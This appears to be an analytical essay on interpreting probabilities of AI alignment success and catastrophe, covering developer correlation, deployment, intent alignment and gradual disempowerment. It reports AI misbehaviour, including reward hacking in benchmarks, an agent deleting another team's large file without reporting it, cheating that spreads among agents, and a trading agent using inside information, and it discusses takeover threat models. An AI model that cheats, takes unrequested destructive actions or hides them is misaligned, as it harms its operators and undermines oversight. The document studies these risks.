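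If outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.999%. Two people with exactly the same beliefs could say, respectively, that somebody will almost certainly align their AI and that there is a 41% chance of somebody failing.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe also depends on how often aligned systems stop misaligned ones. We assume that they stop each misaligned system with the same probability, independently of the others, and that nothing prevents a catastrophe if all five developers fail.

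| How the outcomes are related | At least one succeeds | All five succeed | No catastrophe, if aligned systems stop half of the misaligned ones | No catastrophe, if they stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.999% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No two ever fail together | 100% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

Correlation between developers' outcomes makes universal success more likely, but it can make survival less likely. If aligned systems stop only half of the misaligned ones, it's safer for developers to succeed or fail together, because fewer futures then contain any failure. Spreading the failures out is safer when aligned systems are good at stopping misaligned ones, because there is then nearly always an aligned system to deal with them. In this example, correlated and spread-out failures are about equally safe when aligned systems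 stop 80% of the misaligned ones.

The chance that every developer succeeds also depends on how many there are. If 20 developers each have an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 12%. For that chance to be 90%, each developer would need a 99.5% chance of success.

Real developers are also unlikely to have equal chances of success. Suppose four have a 98% chance each and a careless fifth has 50%. The average across all five is about 88%, but if their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only 46%. That chance can't exceed 50%, however the outcomes are related, because the careless developer has to succeed too.

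### What makes developers succeed or fail together

The most obvious shared cause is the difficulty of alignment. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and every developer succeeds, and a 20% chance that it is hard and each developer has an independent 50% chance. Each developer still has a 90% chance overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that all five succeed is about 81% instead of 59%. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is should therefore expect some correlation between developers' outcomes, even if the developers never share anything.

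Developers who use the same training methods may run into the same flaw, and a developer who copies a rival's model or trains on its outputs may inherit its faults. Many companies can build on a single open-weight model, which anyone can download. If that model has a hidden defect, all the models built on it may have the same defect.

Developers can have different outcomes because their budgets and levels of caution differ. A company may know how to make its AI safer but decide not to spend the money. It may also copy the abilities of a competitor's AI without copying the competitor's safety work.

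In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that shows how much current models differ. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has tested 20 models. In one scenario, the company asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. Faisal reports that the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

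| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top don't mean much, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, so models are far from perfectly correlated on this kind of behaviour. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even "each developer" may be too coarse a unit, because one company can have models with very different rates in use at the same time.

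Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. So today's developers seem to share this problem but to have reduced it by different amounts.

### Why a cheating rate is not a probability of alignment success

The 0.8% rate describes how often a model does something across many runs. A probability of alignment success describes how likely it is that a system, possibly one that doesn't exist yet, won't turn against its operators when it could get away with it. A rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.2% chance that OpenAI has aligned its model. A model may cheat in half of its runs with no aim beyond finishing the task, and never cheating in a test doesn't rule out that a model is secretly waiting for a chance to take over.

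The cheating rate also depends on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% without any change to the models' training. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to cheat.

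Different tests can rank companies differently too. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Gray Swan's results put the two companies in the opposite order. The models and tasks were different, so neither test is necessarily wrong. UK AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

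Even a low rate of cheating produces many cheats when people use a model a lot. At 0.8% per task, we should expect about eight cheats in 1,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. If a single cheat could be catastrophic, 0.8% would be far too high. Most cheats are far less dangerous than that, so the rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk without some estimate of the harm each cheat does.

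Cheating rates are still useful evidence. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. A high rate suggests that a developer hasn't solved the problem even where people can catch the AI, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that the developer will succeed with systems that people can't check.

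### The argument that one success is not enough

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong in 2024, "If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?" He thought this frighteningly likely, though not inevitable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If developers solve alignment, they will probably use the solution to build AI that follows its owners' instructions.
2. The first owners probably won't use their AI to stop everyone else from building one. If progress is gradual, doing so would be risky and perhaps bloody.
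3. More and more people will therefore get AI that follows instructions and can improve itself.
4. Whoever attacks first will have a large advantage, for example by letting their AI improve itself in secret.
5. Sooner or later somebody will attack, and the result will be a disaster.

Even though the argument assumes alignment is solved, someone who gives each step an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do gets a 33% chance of disaster by this route. Herd's attacker is a person misusing an obedient AI, but the attack could also come from an AI whose developer got alignment wrong. The more people can build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the safety work and build an AI that attacks without being told to.

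The second step is one of the easier ones to doubt, because stopping everyone else doesn't have to mean one dramatic attack by one company. Holden Karnofsky, who has written several accounts of how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, describes a more gradual way. A few companies first adopt a voluntary safety standard. Governments turn it into law, and one or more of them enforce it on other countries by means that range from the threat of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Dangerous AI would still be possible to build, but difficult and risky. (Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder of Anthropic, as he discloses.)

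Karnofsky separates two problems that people tend to combine under the phrase "solving alignment". The initial alignment problem is to build the first AI that is both safe and roughly as capable as people. The deployment problem is to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous system once somebody knows how to build a safe one.

He gives two reasons why solving the first does not solve the second. Developers will build more advanced AI, partly with the help of the safe systems, and the methods that worked at human level may stop working. Powerful AI will also become cheaper to build, until someone particularly careless or malicious can build it.

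If someone estimates an 80% chance of solving the initial alignment problem and a 60% chance of solving the deployment problem after that, their estimates imply a 48% chance of solving both. A lab's safety researcher might report the 80%, which concerns the problem they work on, while a government planning for survival would need a figure closer to 48%. The 48% is a lower bound on the chance of survival, because humanity might fail at one of the problems and survive by luck.

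### Can aligned systems contain the rest?

Karnofsky is fairly hopeful about the deployment problem because the first safe systems could help solve it. An AI that can do a researcher's work can run as many copies, which could study alignment, look for signs of danger in other models and check whether developers follow the rules. If safe systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones, the owners of the safe systems can use that advantage to keep dangerous ones rare, which increases the advantage.

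He names three developments that could bring this about. Researchers might find a cheap method of alignment that keeps working as AI improves. A convincing demonstration of AI's dangers might persuade governments to police it strictly. Or AI might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems.

He concedes that a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe despite being heavily outnumbered, which he considers plausible but less than 50% likely. Whether he is right depends largely on how big a lead the careful developers have, how much safety measures hold them back, and whether defence can keep up with attack.

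#### The lead

A lead gives careful developers time to use their aligned systems before anyone else has comparable ones. Karnofsky thinks a lead of several months could be enough for a huge amount of automated alignment research.

One measure of the lead is how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the best commercial one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts this lag at about three months on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier on a general index of ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its developer released it in November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

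Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on those with private questions. Open models may do better on public benchmarks partly because their training data includes some of the questions.

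Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer. But the leading lab's nearest rival may be another company with a closed model, which could be much less than three months behind. A lead also disappears if somebody steals the model. Karnofsky therefore counts information security among the most useful kinds of work, and thinks even imperfect protection could delay thieves by months.

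Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't take them back, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. If open-weight models become dangerous, the number of "developers" in the five-developer example could grow to thousands.

#### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra time or money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI safe. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless rival in building a new generation of AI. If safety work adds two months, the careful developer still finishes a month ahead, but if it adds four, the rival finishes first.

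The tax also delays the leader again with every generation. One two-month delay cuts the three-month lead to one month, and the next would put the rival ahead. To stay ahead, the leader needs its aligned AI to speed up its work, the tax to fall, or someone to impose the tax on the rival too.

A low alignment tax also makes other developers more likely to succeed, because even a company that doesn't care much about safety has little reason to refuse a method that requires almost no sacrifice. Karnofsky thinks a method that requires so little and is reliable far beyond human level is unlikely to arrive soon, though not impossible. Carlsmith's standard of fully competitive safety, under which careful developers can always keep pace with reckless ones, would require such a method.

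Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with American models, the models' guardrails interfered, according to Axios. The company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

#### Defence that keeps up with attack

If misaligned systems keep appearing, aligned ones have to stop nearly all of them. If 100 independent attempts could each be catastrophic, a 99% chance of stopping each one gives only a 37% chance of stopping them all. At 99.9%, the chance of stopping them all is about 90%. The required reliability therefore rises with the number of people who can build or download a dangerous AI.

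Defenders can have more computing power than attackers, work openly and get help from governments. But they may need the cooperation of millions of people who are slow to act. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, revealing where the flaws were, but hadn't yet sent the fixes to users.

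This example shows that defenders can have equally good AI, find a flaw first and still be too late. But it covers one type of attack on one program, and it doesn't settle whether attack or defence will have the advantage when both sides have much better AI. Faster updates would help in this case, but biological attacks may be even harder to defend against, since people can't update their bodies the way they update a browser.

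### Risk from many AIs that are each aligned

Some forecasters think most of the danger would remain even if every developer succeeded at alignment. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch confirmed on LessWrong that he put the probability of human extinction at roughly 80%. Most of that was a roughly 50% probability that interactions among many AI systems would cause extinction some years after developers had built individually safe AIs.

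If the 50% is part of the 80%, Critch must have given at least a 50% chance to developers building individually safe systems. He could have given it as much as 70%, if he expected such systems in every future where humanity survives (20%) as well as in those where interactions destroy it (50%). Unsafe systems would then destroy humanity in the other 30%. Someone with those beliefs could truthfully report a 70% chance of alignment success and a 20% chance of survival.

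This scenario doesn't require any developer to fail at alignment, so none of the four events covers it. Critch is concerned that companies and countries with powerful AI will have to bargain, cooperate and govern one another, and may fail to do so. Competition could then produce the economic drift that Duvenaud described, as companies that keep humans involved in their decisions lose customers to those that don't.

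The commenter suggested that people could ask their safe AIs to solve the bargaining problem. That would work only if the AIs were good at such problems, which the commenter considered partly philosophical, and if rival owners accepted the answer. An AI can be obedient and excellent at engineering without being wise about cooperation. Critch had no story of how humanity would succeed. His best guess, which he called "not an optimistic one", was a worldwide system of rules covering all spending on computing power.

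Another LessWrong commenter also saw interactions as the main danger, but put the chance of doom at only 20–30%, around a third of Critch's total. The commenter expected developers to align single systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over. The commenter thought most of the risk came from people being unable to manage complex systems of many AIs, and from an economy that no longer depended on humans. Both Critch and the commenter would expect most of the danger to remain after a lab aligned its own model.

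There is some early evidence that AI agents behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

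The agents cheated on automatically checked tasks, which is very different from the collapse of bargaining between countries that Critch has in mind. But the cheating shows that a developer who tests an agent alone and sees it behave well may still not know how it will behave among other agents. If bad behaviour spread in the same way between different companies' agents, one careless developer could make the others' systems less safe, and outcomes that looked independent in the laboratory would become correlated once the agents worked together.

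## AI that does what its operators want versus a good outcome

Critch expected most of the danger to come after developers had built individually safe AIs. People like him are hard to place on a scale from optimist to pessimist, because they think AI will probably do what its operators want but that things will probably still go badly. The definition of "aligned" determines how far apart those two probabilities can be.

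### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He has since called this intent alignment, for instance on the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what H wants.

Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. An assistant that buys apples for its operator, not knowing that the operator prefers oranges, is still aligned. Learning about the oranges would make it better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI can also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That last mistake could be fatal, so even someone certain that the first superintelligence will be intent-aligned can't rule out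 a takeover by its successor.

Intent alignment is different from obedience. An AI that follows orders only because its operators could switch it off is obedient but not aligned, and it may stop obeying once they can't. An aligned AI may depart from the letter of an instruction if it thinks its operators meant something else. Christiano wants it to decide for itself whether to ask them, weighing how much the decision matters to them against how annoying the question would be.

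H is a particular person or group, so an intent-aligned AI needn't share humanity's values. (Complete alignment, in which AIs share the values we would endorse after ideal reflection, is far more demanding.) If a dictator asks an AI to find and jail every opponent, and it does its best because that is what the dictator wants, it is aligned with the dictator but not with the people in jail. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe if a billionaire used obedient AIs to seize the Earth and kill almost everyone who didn't share his ideology, because humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome, so an estimate has to define "good" as carefully as it defines "aligned".

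A user's own mistakes are a harder case. Suppose a power company executive asks an AI to save money by cutting the grid's safety margin, which will cause a month-long blackout. If the AI doesn't foresee the blackout, it is aligned but ignorant. If it does, it should normally warn the executive, who presumably wants the savings but not the blackout. But if the executive insists after hearing the warning, the AI can help cause the disaster while still trying to do what the executive wants. Christiano concedes that "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem.

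### From alignment to a good outcome

The probability of a good outcome has two parts, one from futures where AI is aligned and one from futures where it isn't:

P(good) = P(aligned) × P(good | aligned) + P(not aligned) × P(good | not aligned)

Suppose someone thinks AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and that the chance of a good outcome is 60% if it is aligned and 10% if it isn't. Their overall chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. With the same beliefs, they could report an 80% chance of success if success means alignment, or 50% if it means a good outcome.

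People often leave out the chance that misaligned AI still leads to a good outcome, as if misalignment always meant disaster. But people might contain a misaligned AI, or its goals might happen to be good. Misalignment could even help if the operators are bad enough. For example, an AI that refuses to jail a dictator's opponents is misaligned with the dictator, but everyone else is better off.

The formula also shows how much alignment work can achieve. In this example, raising P(aligned) from 80% to 90% raises P(good) by 5 points, to 55%, while raising P(good | aligned) from 60% to 70% raises it by 8 points, to 58%. People who are more confident that AI will be aligned should care more about what happens afterwards.

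### Baumann's two estimates

Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, put the chance of successful alignment at about 90% in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* (2018), and at about 80% after taking into account thoughtful people who were more pessimistic. Success meant only that AI would behave more or less as its operators intended, apart from occasional bugs. Baumann expected AI to arrive gradually enough for people to fix problems as they appeared, and thought companies would invest heavily in alignment because an AI that doesn't reliably do what you want isn't much use.

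This definition concerns behaviour, while Christiano's concerns motives. In a reply to Baumann, Wei Dai argued that the economic incentive is only to build AI that is useful in the short term, and that a company could profit in the short term by using rewards and punishments to control an AI that shares none of its goals. Such an AI would behave as intended as long as the rewards worked, but it would never be intent-aligned.

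In the discussion below the post, Baumann gave a second, much gloomier estimate, putting the chance of "something not going well" at much more than 10% and plausibly more than 50%. This estimate included value drift, failures of cooperation and security, and "economic dynamics riding roughshod over human values".

If P(aligned) is 80% and P(good) is below 50%, then P(good | aligned) must be below 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is the most generous case, in which a good outcome is impossible without alignment. If misaligned AI had a 20% chance of turning out well, the limit would fall to 57.5%. Either way, Baumann's figures leave more than 30 percentage points for futures in which AI does what its operators intend and something still goes wrong, against at most 20 for futures in which alignment fails. (All this takes "something not going well" as the opposite of a good outcome, though Baumann may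 have been counting fairly mild disappointments.)

Baumann's post warned that "not all human intentions are good intentions", and that many AIs, each serving its own operator, might together produce trends that nobody intended. Baumann wasn't sure that aligned AI would be any improvement from the viewpoint of someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. The post therefore recommended considering work on what people value, on AI policy and on preventing malicious use.

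### Wei Dai's request for a common scale

Dai was less interested in whether Baumann was right than in whether Baumann was an optimist. He found it unfortunate that people weren't "using a common scale for estimating AI risk", and listed three estimates that he couldn't put in order:

| Who | Estimate | What it measures | Condition or time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann | 80–90% | Chance that AI does broadly what its operators intend | By the time advanced AI exists |
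| Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours | 1–10% | Chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence | Within 100 years |
| Christiano | About 20% | Share of the future's value that alignment destroys | If AI is solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", which he thought more than 1/3 likely |

Wiblin's estimate puzzled Dai because it was the lowest, even though it seemed to cover the broadest range of failures. But it doesn't contradict Baumann's. Someone can give narrow alignment a 20% chance of failing and serious catastrophe a 10% chance, if at most half of the failures become catastrophes. Baumann did expect many failures to be survivable, since a single misaligned system among many probably couldn't take over the world, but still found 1–10% very low.

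Christiano's 20% is an expected loss of the future's value, so it resembles a probability of catastrophe only if it means a 20% chance of losing everything. It could also mean the certain loss of a fifth of that value.

Wiblin based his estimate on interviews with several people, including Bostrom and Leike. Dai wondered whether the interviewees had wanted to avoid sounding alarmist, or had already adjusted their estimates towards those of less worried people. That kind of adjustment moved Baumann's estimate by 10 points, so anyone designing a common scale would have to specify whether people should report their own judgement or a compromise with everyone else's.

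Baumann agreed that a common scale would be valuable. Dai also pointed out that some people use "alignment" in a broad sense and would overestimate Baumann's optimism, so Baumann added "narrow" to the title.

### Newer estimates

Garriga-Alonso (2025), a more recent optimist about intent alignment, makes the same distinction in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that "intent-alignment is basically happening" and that existing tools will probably be enough. More training has made models smarter and better at following their developers' intent, which usually but not always includes what the user wants. In one experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers traded on inside information. Garriga-Alonso thinks it was trying to please them, because it misbehaved nearly 100% of the time when clearly told to make such trades and nearly 0% of the time when clearly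 told not to. Models also write out much of their reasoning, and Garriga-Alonso had never seen one plan a takeover in it.

This evidence comes from systems that people could still oversee, and newer results are more mixed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't want, and some of the models that Gray Swan tested cheated in more than half of their runs. One commenter tried to test the thesis on a much more capable AI by asking whether a leading lab, using methods like today's, could build one that blocks every other attempt at artificial general intelligence until 2125, otherwise disturbs the world as little as possible, and then destroys itself. The commenter thought humanity was nowhere near being able to. Garriga-Alonso put the chance of an alignment failure in such a project at about 5%, but doubted that any AI could become powerful enough to do the job.

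The commenter also expected AIs to disempower humans by default. Garriga-Alonso more or less agreed, but expected the cause to be economic competition, not misaligned intent, and had no idea what to do about it. Garriga-Alonso's post lists remaining problems, including a permanent "God-Emperor", the suffering of animals and digital minds, and markets that destroy everything of value. Reading the post's title as a forecast that AI will go well would therefore be a mistake.

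An online reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave separate numbers for these dangers. The reviewer put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

- Somebody builds superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training doesn't align them (30%).
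- Better alignment methods don't work either (30%).
- No near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down in time (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The first three give an 8.1% chance that somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence. The last two give a 32% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, so in this reviewer's view humanity has about a two-thirds chance of avoiding catastrophe even if alignment fails. This differs greatly from assuming that the last term of the formula is zero.

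The reviewer estimated about an 8% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future for reasons other than misalignment, three times the chance they gave to misalignment causing it. Together, the two estimates leave about an 89% chance of avoiding both outcomes. But the reviewer expected most of the lost value to come from futures in which people avoid both and then make the world much worse than it could have been.

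Specialists in existential risk also seem to be paying more attention to aligned AI. In the February 2026 survey of summit attendees, 43 of 59 respondents (73%) wanted the field to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The average response was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For misaligned AI takeover, the average was −0.14, mainly because respondents who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032 wanted to put fewer resources into it.

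These scores don't show that the respondents think human takeover is more likely. One said they answered mainly based on what was most neglected, and misaligned AI already gets a lot of attention. A critic said some people may have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget. The critic also said the organisers had promoted memos about human takeover to the attendees. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

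### Gradual disempowerment

Aligned AI could lead to a bad outcome if it obeyed a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could also do so without anyone intending harm. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI does that work, the main protection disappears.

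The economy is the simplest example. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies sell people what they want because people have money, which most of them get because employers need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't, wages disappear, and production gradually shifts to what the owners of money and machines want.

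States would also have less reason to look after their citizens. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its people. AI could also staff the police and predict protests.

Kulveit and colleagues think that even a healthy government's efforts to repair a damaged economy can backfire. If the state supports everyone out of AI profits, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

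In this story, the drift can happen without any AI disobeying, while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors said that the operators are mostly institutions, and that institutions are much less aligned with humans than they seem. An AI that serves a company's drive to grow is intent-aligned with the company, even if that growth harms people.

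The result might be mild. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay rich but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin there could be a long, comfortable period before machines and humans had to compete for a scarce resource.

Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This includes futures in which alignment fails, so it is not the chance of doom if AI is aligned. He thinks the most likely future is one in which humanity is partly disempowered and then fails at alignment anyway, or in which a faster takeover comes first. Suppose he gave alignment failure a 50% chance and expected it always to end in doom. If his total were 75%, the other 25 points would come from the half of futures in which alignment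 succeeds, so the chance of doom given alignment would be 50%.

#### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, objects that the gradual disempowerment argument depends either on misaligned AI or on a few humans gaining all the power. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies and data centres, and aligned AIs can invest on their behalf. If AIs earn anything, governments can tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control, and it's hard to see why they would all keep competing until they lost it. The post's author guesses that a future in which alignment works and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

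A defender of the paper answered with a thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its humans stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to win and its humans to lose control. A critic had already responded to this worry by arguing that people can let AIs make the decisions as long as people still decide how to spend the profits. The disagreement depends on whether ownership would still give people control when they neither do the work nor understand it.

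Duvenaud thinks it might not, and points to kings who once owned everything and became figureheads, though he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would lose their share. Another LessWrong commenter found the example unconvincing because kings lost their power in revolutions, or gave it up after seeing other kings executed, which looks more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual drift.

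The objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but a weaker reason to raise P(good | aligned). If a handful of owners and officials keep control while everyone else loses it, most people would still call the outcome bad. The objection therefore shifts much of the probability from gradual disempowerment to the human takeover that the summit attendees worry about.

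Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the scenario describes a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that each reinforce the next, and Jedlička thinks this neglects how people push back. They may organise, resist or reinterpret what is happening to them, and a trend may reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition and AI-run policing to weaken it. Jedlička is probably right that events will unfold less smoothly than they do in the scenario. That doesn't make a good outcome much more likely, though, because he expects the pushback to include major social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives.

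### A future far short of its potential

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, that people could keep control of AI, avoid tyranny and still waste most of what they might have achieved. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does, and argues that the second has much more room for improvement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are on average 20% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is then 18% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it only to 20%, while making surviving futures half as good as the best on average would raise it to 45%.

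In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future can lose most of its value through a single moral mistake. A rich and peaceful society might, for example, mistreat vast numbers of digital minds because nobody thinks they matter. If value depends on getting many such things right at once, it is more like a product of separate factors than a sum. Six independent factors that each reach 70% of their best level would give 0.7^6, or about 12% of the possible value. Intent-aligned AI doesn't prevent such mistakes, because it helps people do what they want even when they are wrong.

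Aligned AI could also help people find their mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about handing decisions to AI in general, arguing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might do so much better that refusing to hand over control would be a grave mistake. If so, most of the errors that MacAskill fears might not last. But people would have to ask for moral advice and then follow it even when that meant giving something up, and MacAskill doubts that most of them would. He is somewhat more hopeful that groups with different values could make deals that give each most of what it wants.

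This kind of failure is also hard to capture in a formula that treats every outcome as either good or not. Christiano's 2023 list gave 15% to irreversible mistakes without a takeover or mass death, but it counted only futures that humanity had ruined. A future with 20% of the possible value could be far better than the present, and many people would call it good. The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can therefore give humanity about an 89% chance of avoiding catastrophe and still expect most of the lost value to come from futures without one. If a catastrophe destroys all value, the reviewer's 10.6% risk means an expected loss of 10.6% of the future's potential. Futures without a catastrophe account for a larger expected loss if they fall short of the best possible future by more than about 12% on average.

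## Estimates that assume different amounts of safety effort

People who agree on what a good outcome is can still publish different probabilities of reaching it because they assume different amounts of work on safety. They can also publish similar numbers while disagreeing a great deal. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years making AI safe. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk of extinction, which Transformer reported as 5–8%, assumes no further progress on alignment.

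### Solvable, solvable in time, and solved

When someone says that alignment is solvable, they may mean only that a workable method exists and that people would eventually find it. A stronger claim is that people would find and use one in time if they tried hard. A still stronger claim is that they will do so with the effort they will actually make. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he told Transformer that this "doesn't mean it's solved".

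Suppose a researcher gives a 95% chance that a workable method exists. If it does, she thinks a determined and well-coordinated world would have an 80% chance of finding and using it in time, and a world that tries about as hard as today's would have a 30% chance. She gives the determined world a 20% chance of coming about. Her probabilities are then:

- Alignment is solvable: 95%.
- People solve it in time, if the world is determined: 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%.
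- People solve it in time, given what they will actually do: 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 38%.

She can be 95% confident that alignment can be solved and still expect people to fail to solve it. Proof that a method exists would raise her forecast of success only from 38% to 40%, whereas doubling the chance of a determined world would raise it to 47.5%.

Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, similarly said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI is possible but that we won't get it without regulation. He estimates that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from things like nuclear reactors.

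*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment will probably take less work than the Apollo programme and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of it, but doesn't think they are on track to finish before superintelligence arrives. It calls for the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, to gain more time. For example, if 15% of the work is done and the field's output has been growing continuously at 25% a year (an invented rate), the rest would take about 7.6 years at that rate, or about 5 years if the growth rate doubled now. The problem is equally solvable in both cases, but if superintelligence is six years away, researchers would finish in time only with the faster growth.

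### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt describes five situations, ordered by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety:

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation gives people about ten years to invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly and under control. The risk of takeover is 7%.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years of lead time for concentrated work on safety.
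- **Plan C:** The leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, and then quickly hands the work over to AIs, even if the handover is rough.
- **Plan D:** The company shows little interest. A small team inside it uses a limited share of the computing power to get safety research out of the AIs and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create some political will. The risk of takeover is 75%.

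The 68-point difference between Plans A and E comes from what people do. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Greenblatt says that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

We can combine the plans into a single forecast by multiplying the risk under each plan by the chance that the plan describes what happens, then adding the results. If the five plans cover every possibility, the total must lie between 7% and 75%. In the table below, the risks for Plans A and E are Greenblatt's, and the other numbers are invented.

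| Plan | Takeover risk | Chance of this plan, hopeful forecaster | Chance of this plan, gloomy forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 30% | 2% |
| B | 15% (invented) | 30% | 8% |
| C | 30% (invented) | 20% | 20% |
| D | 50% (invented) | 15% | 40% |
| E | 75% | 5% | 30% |
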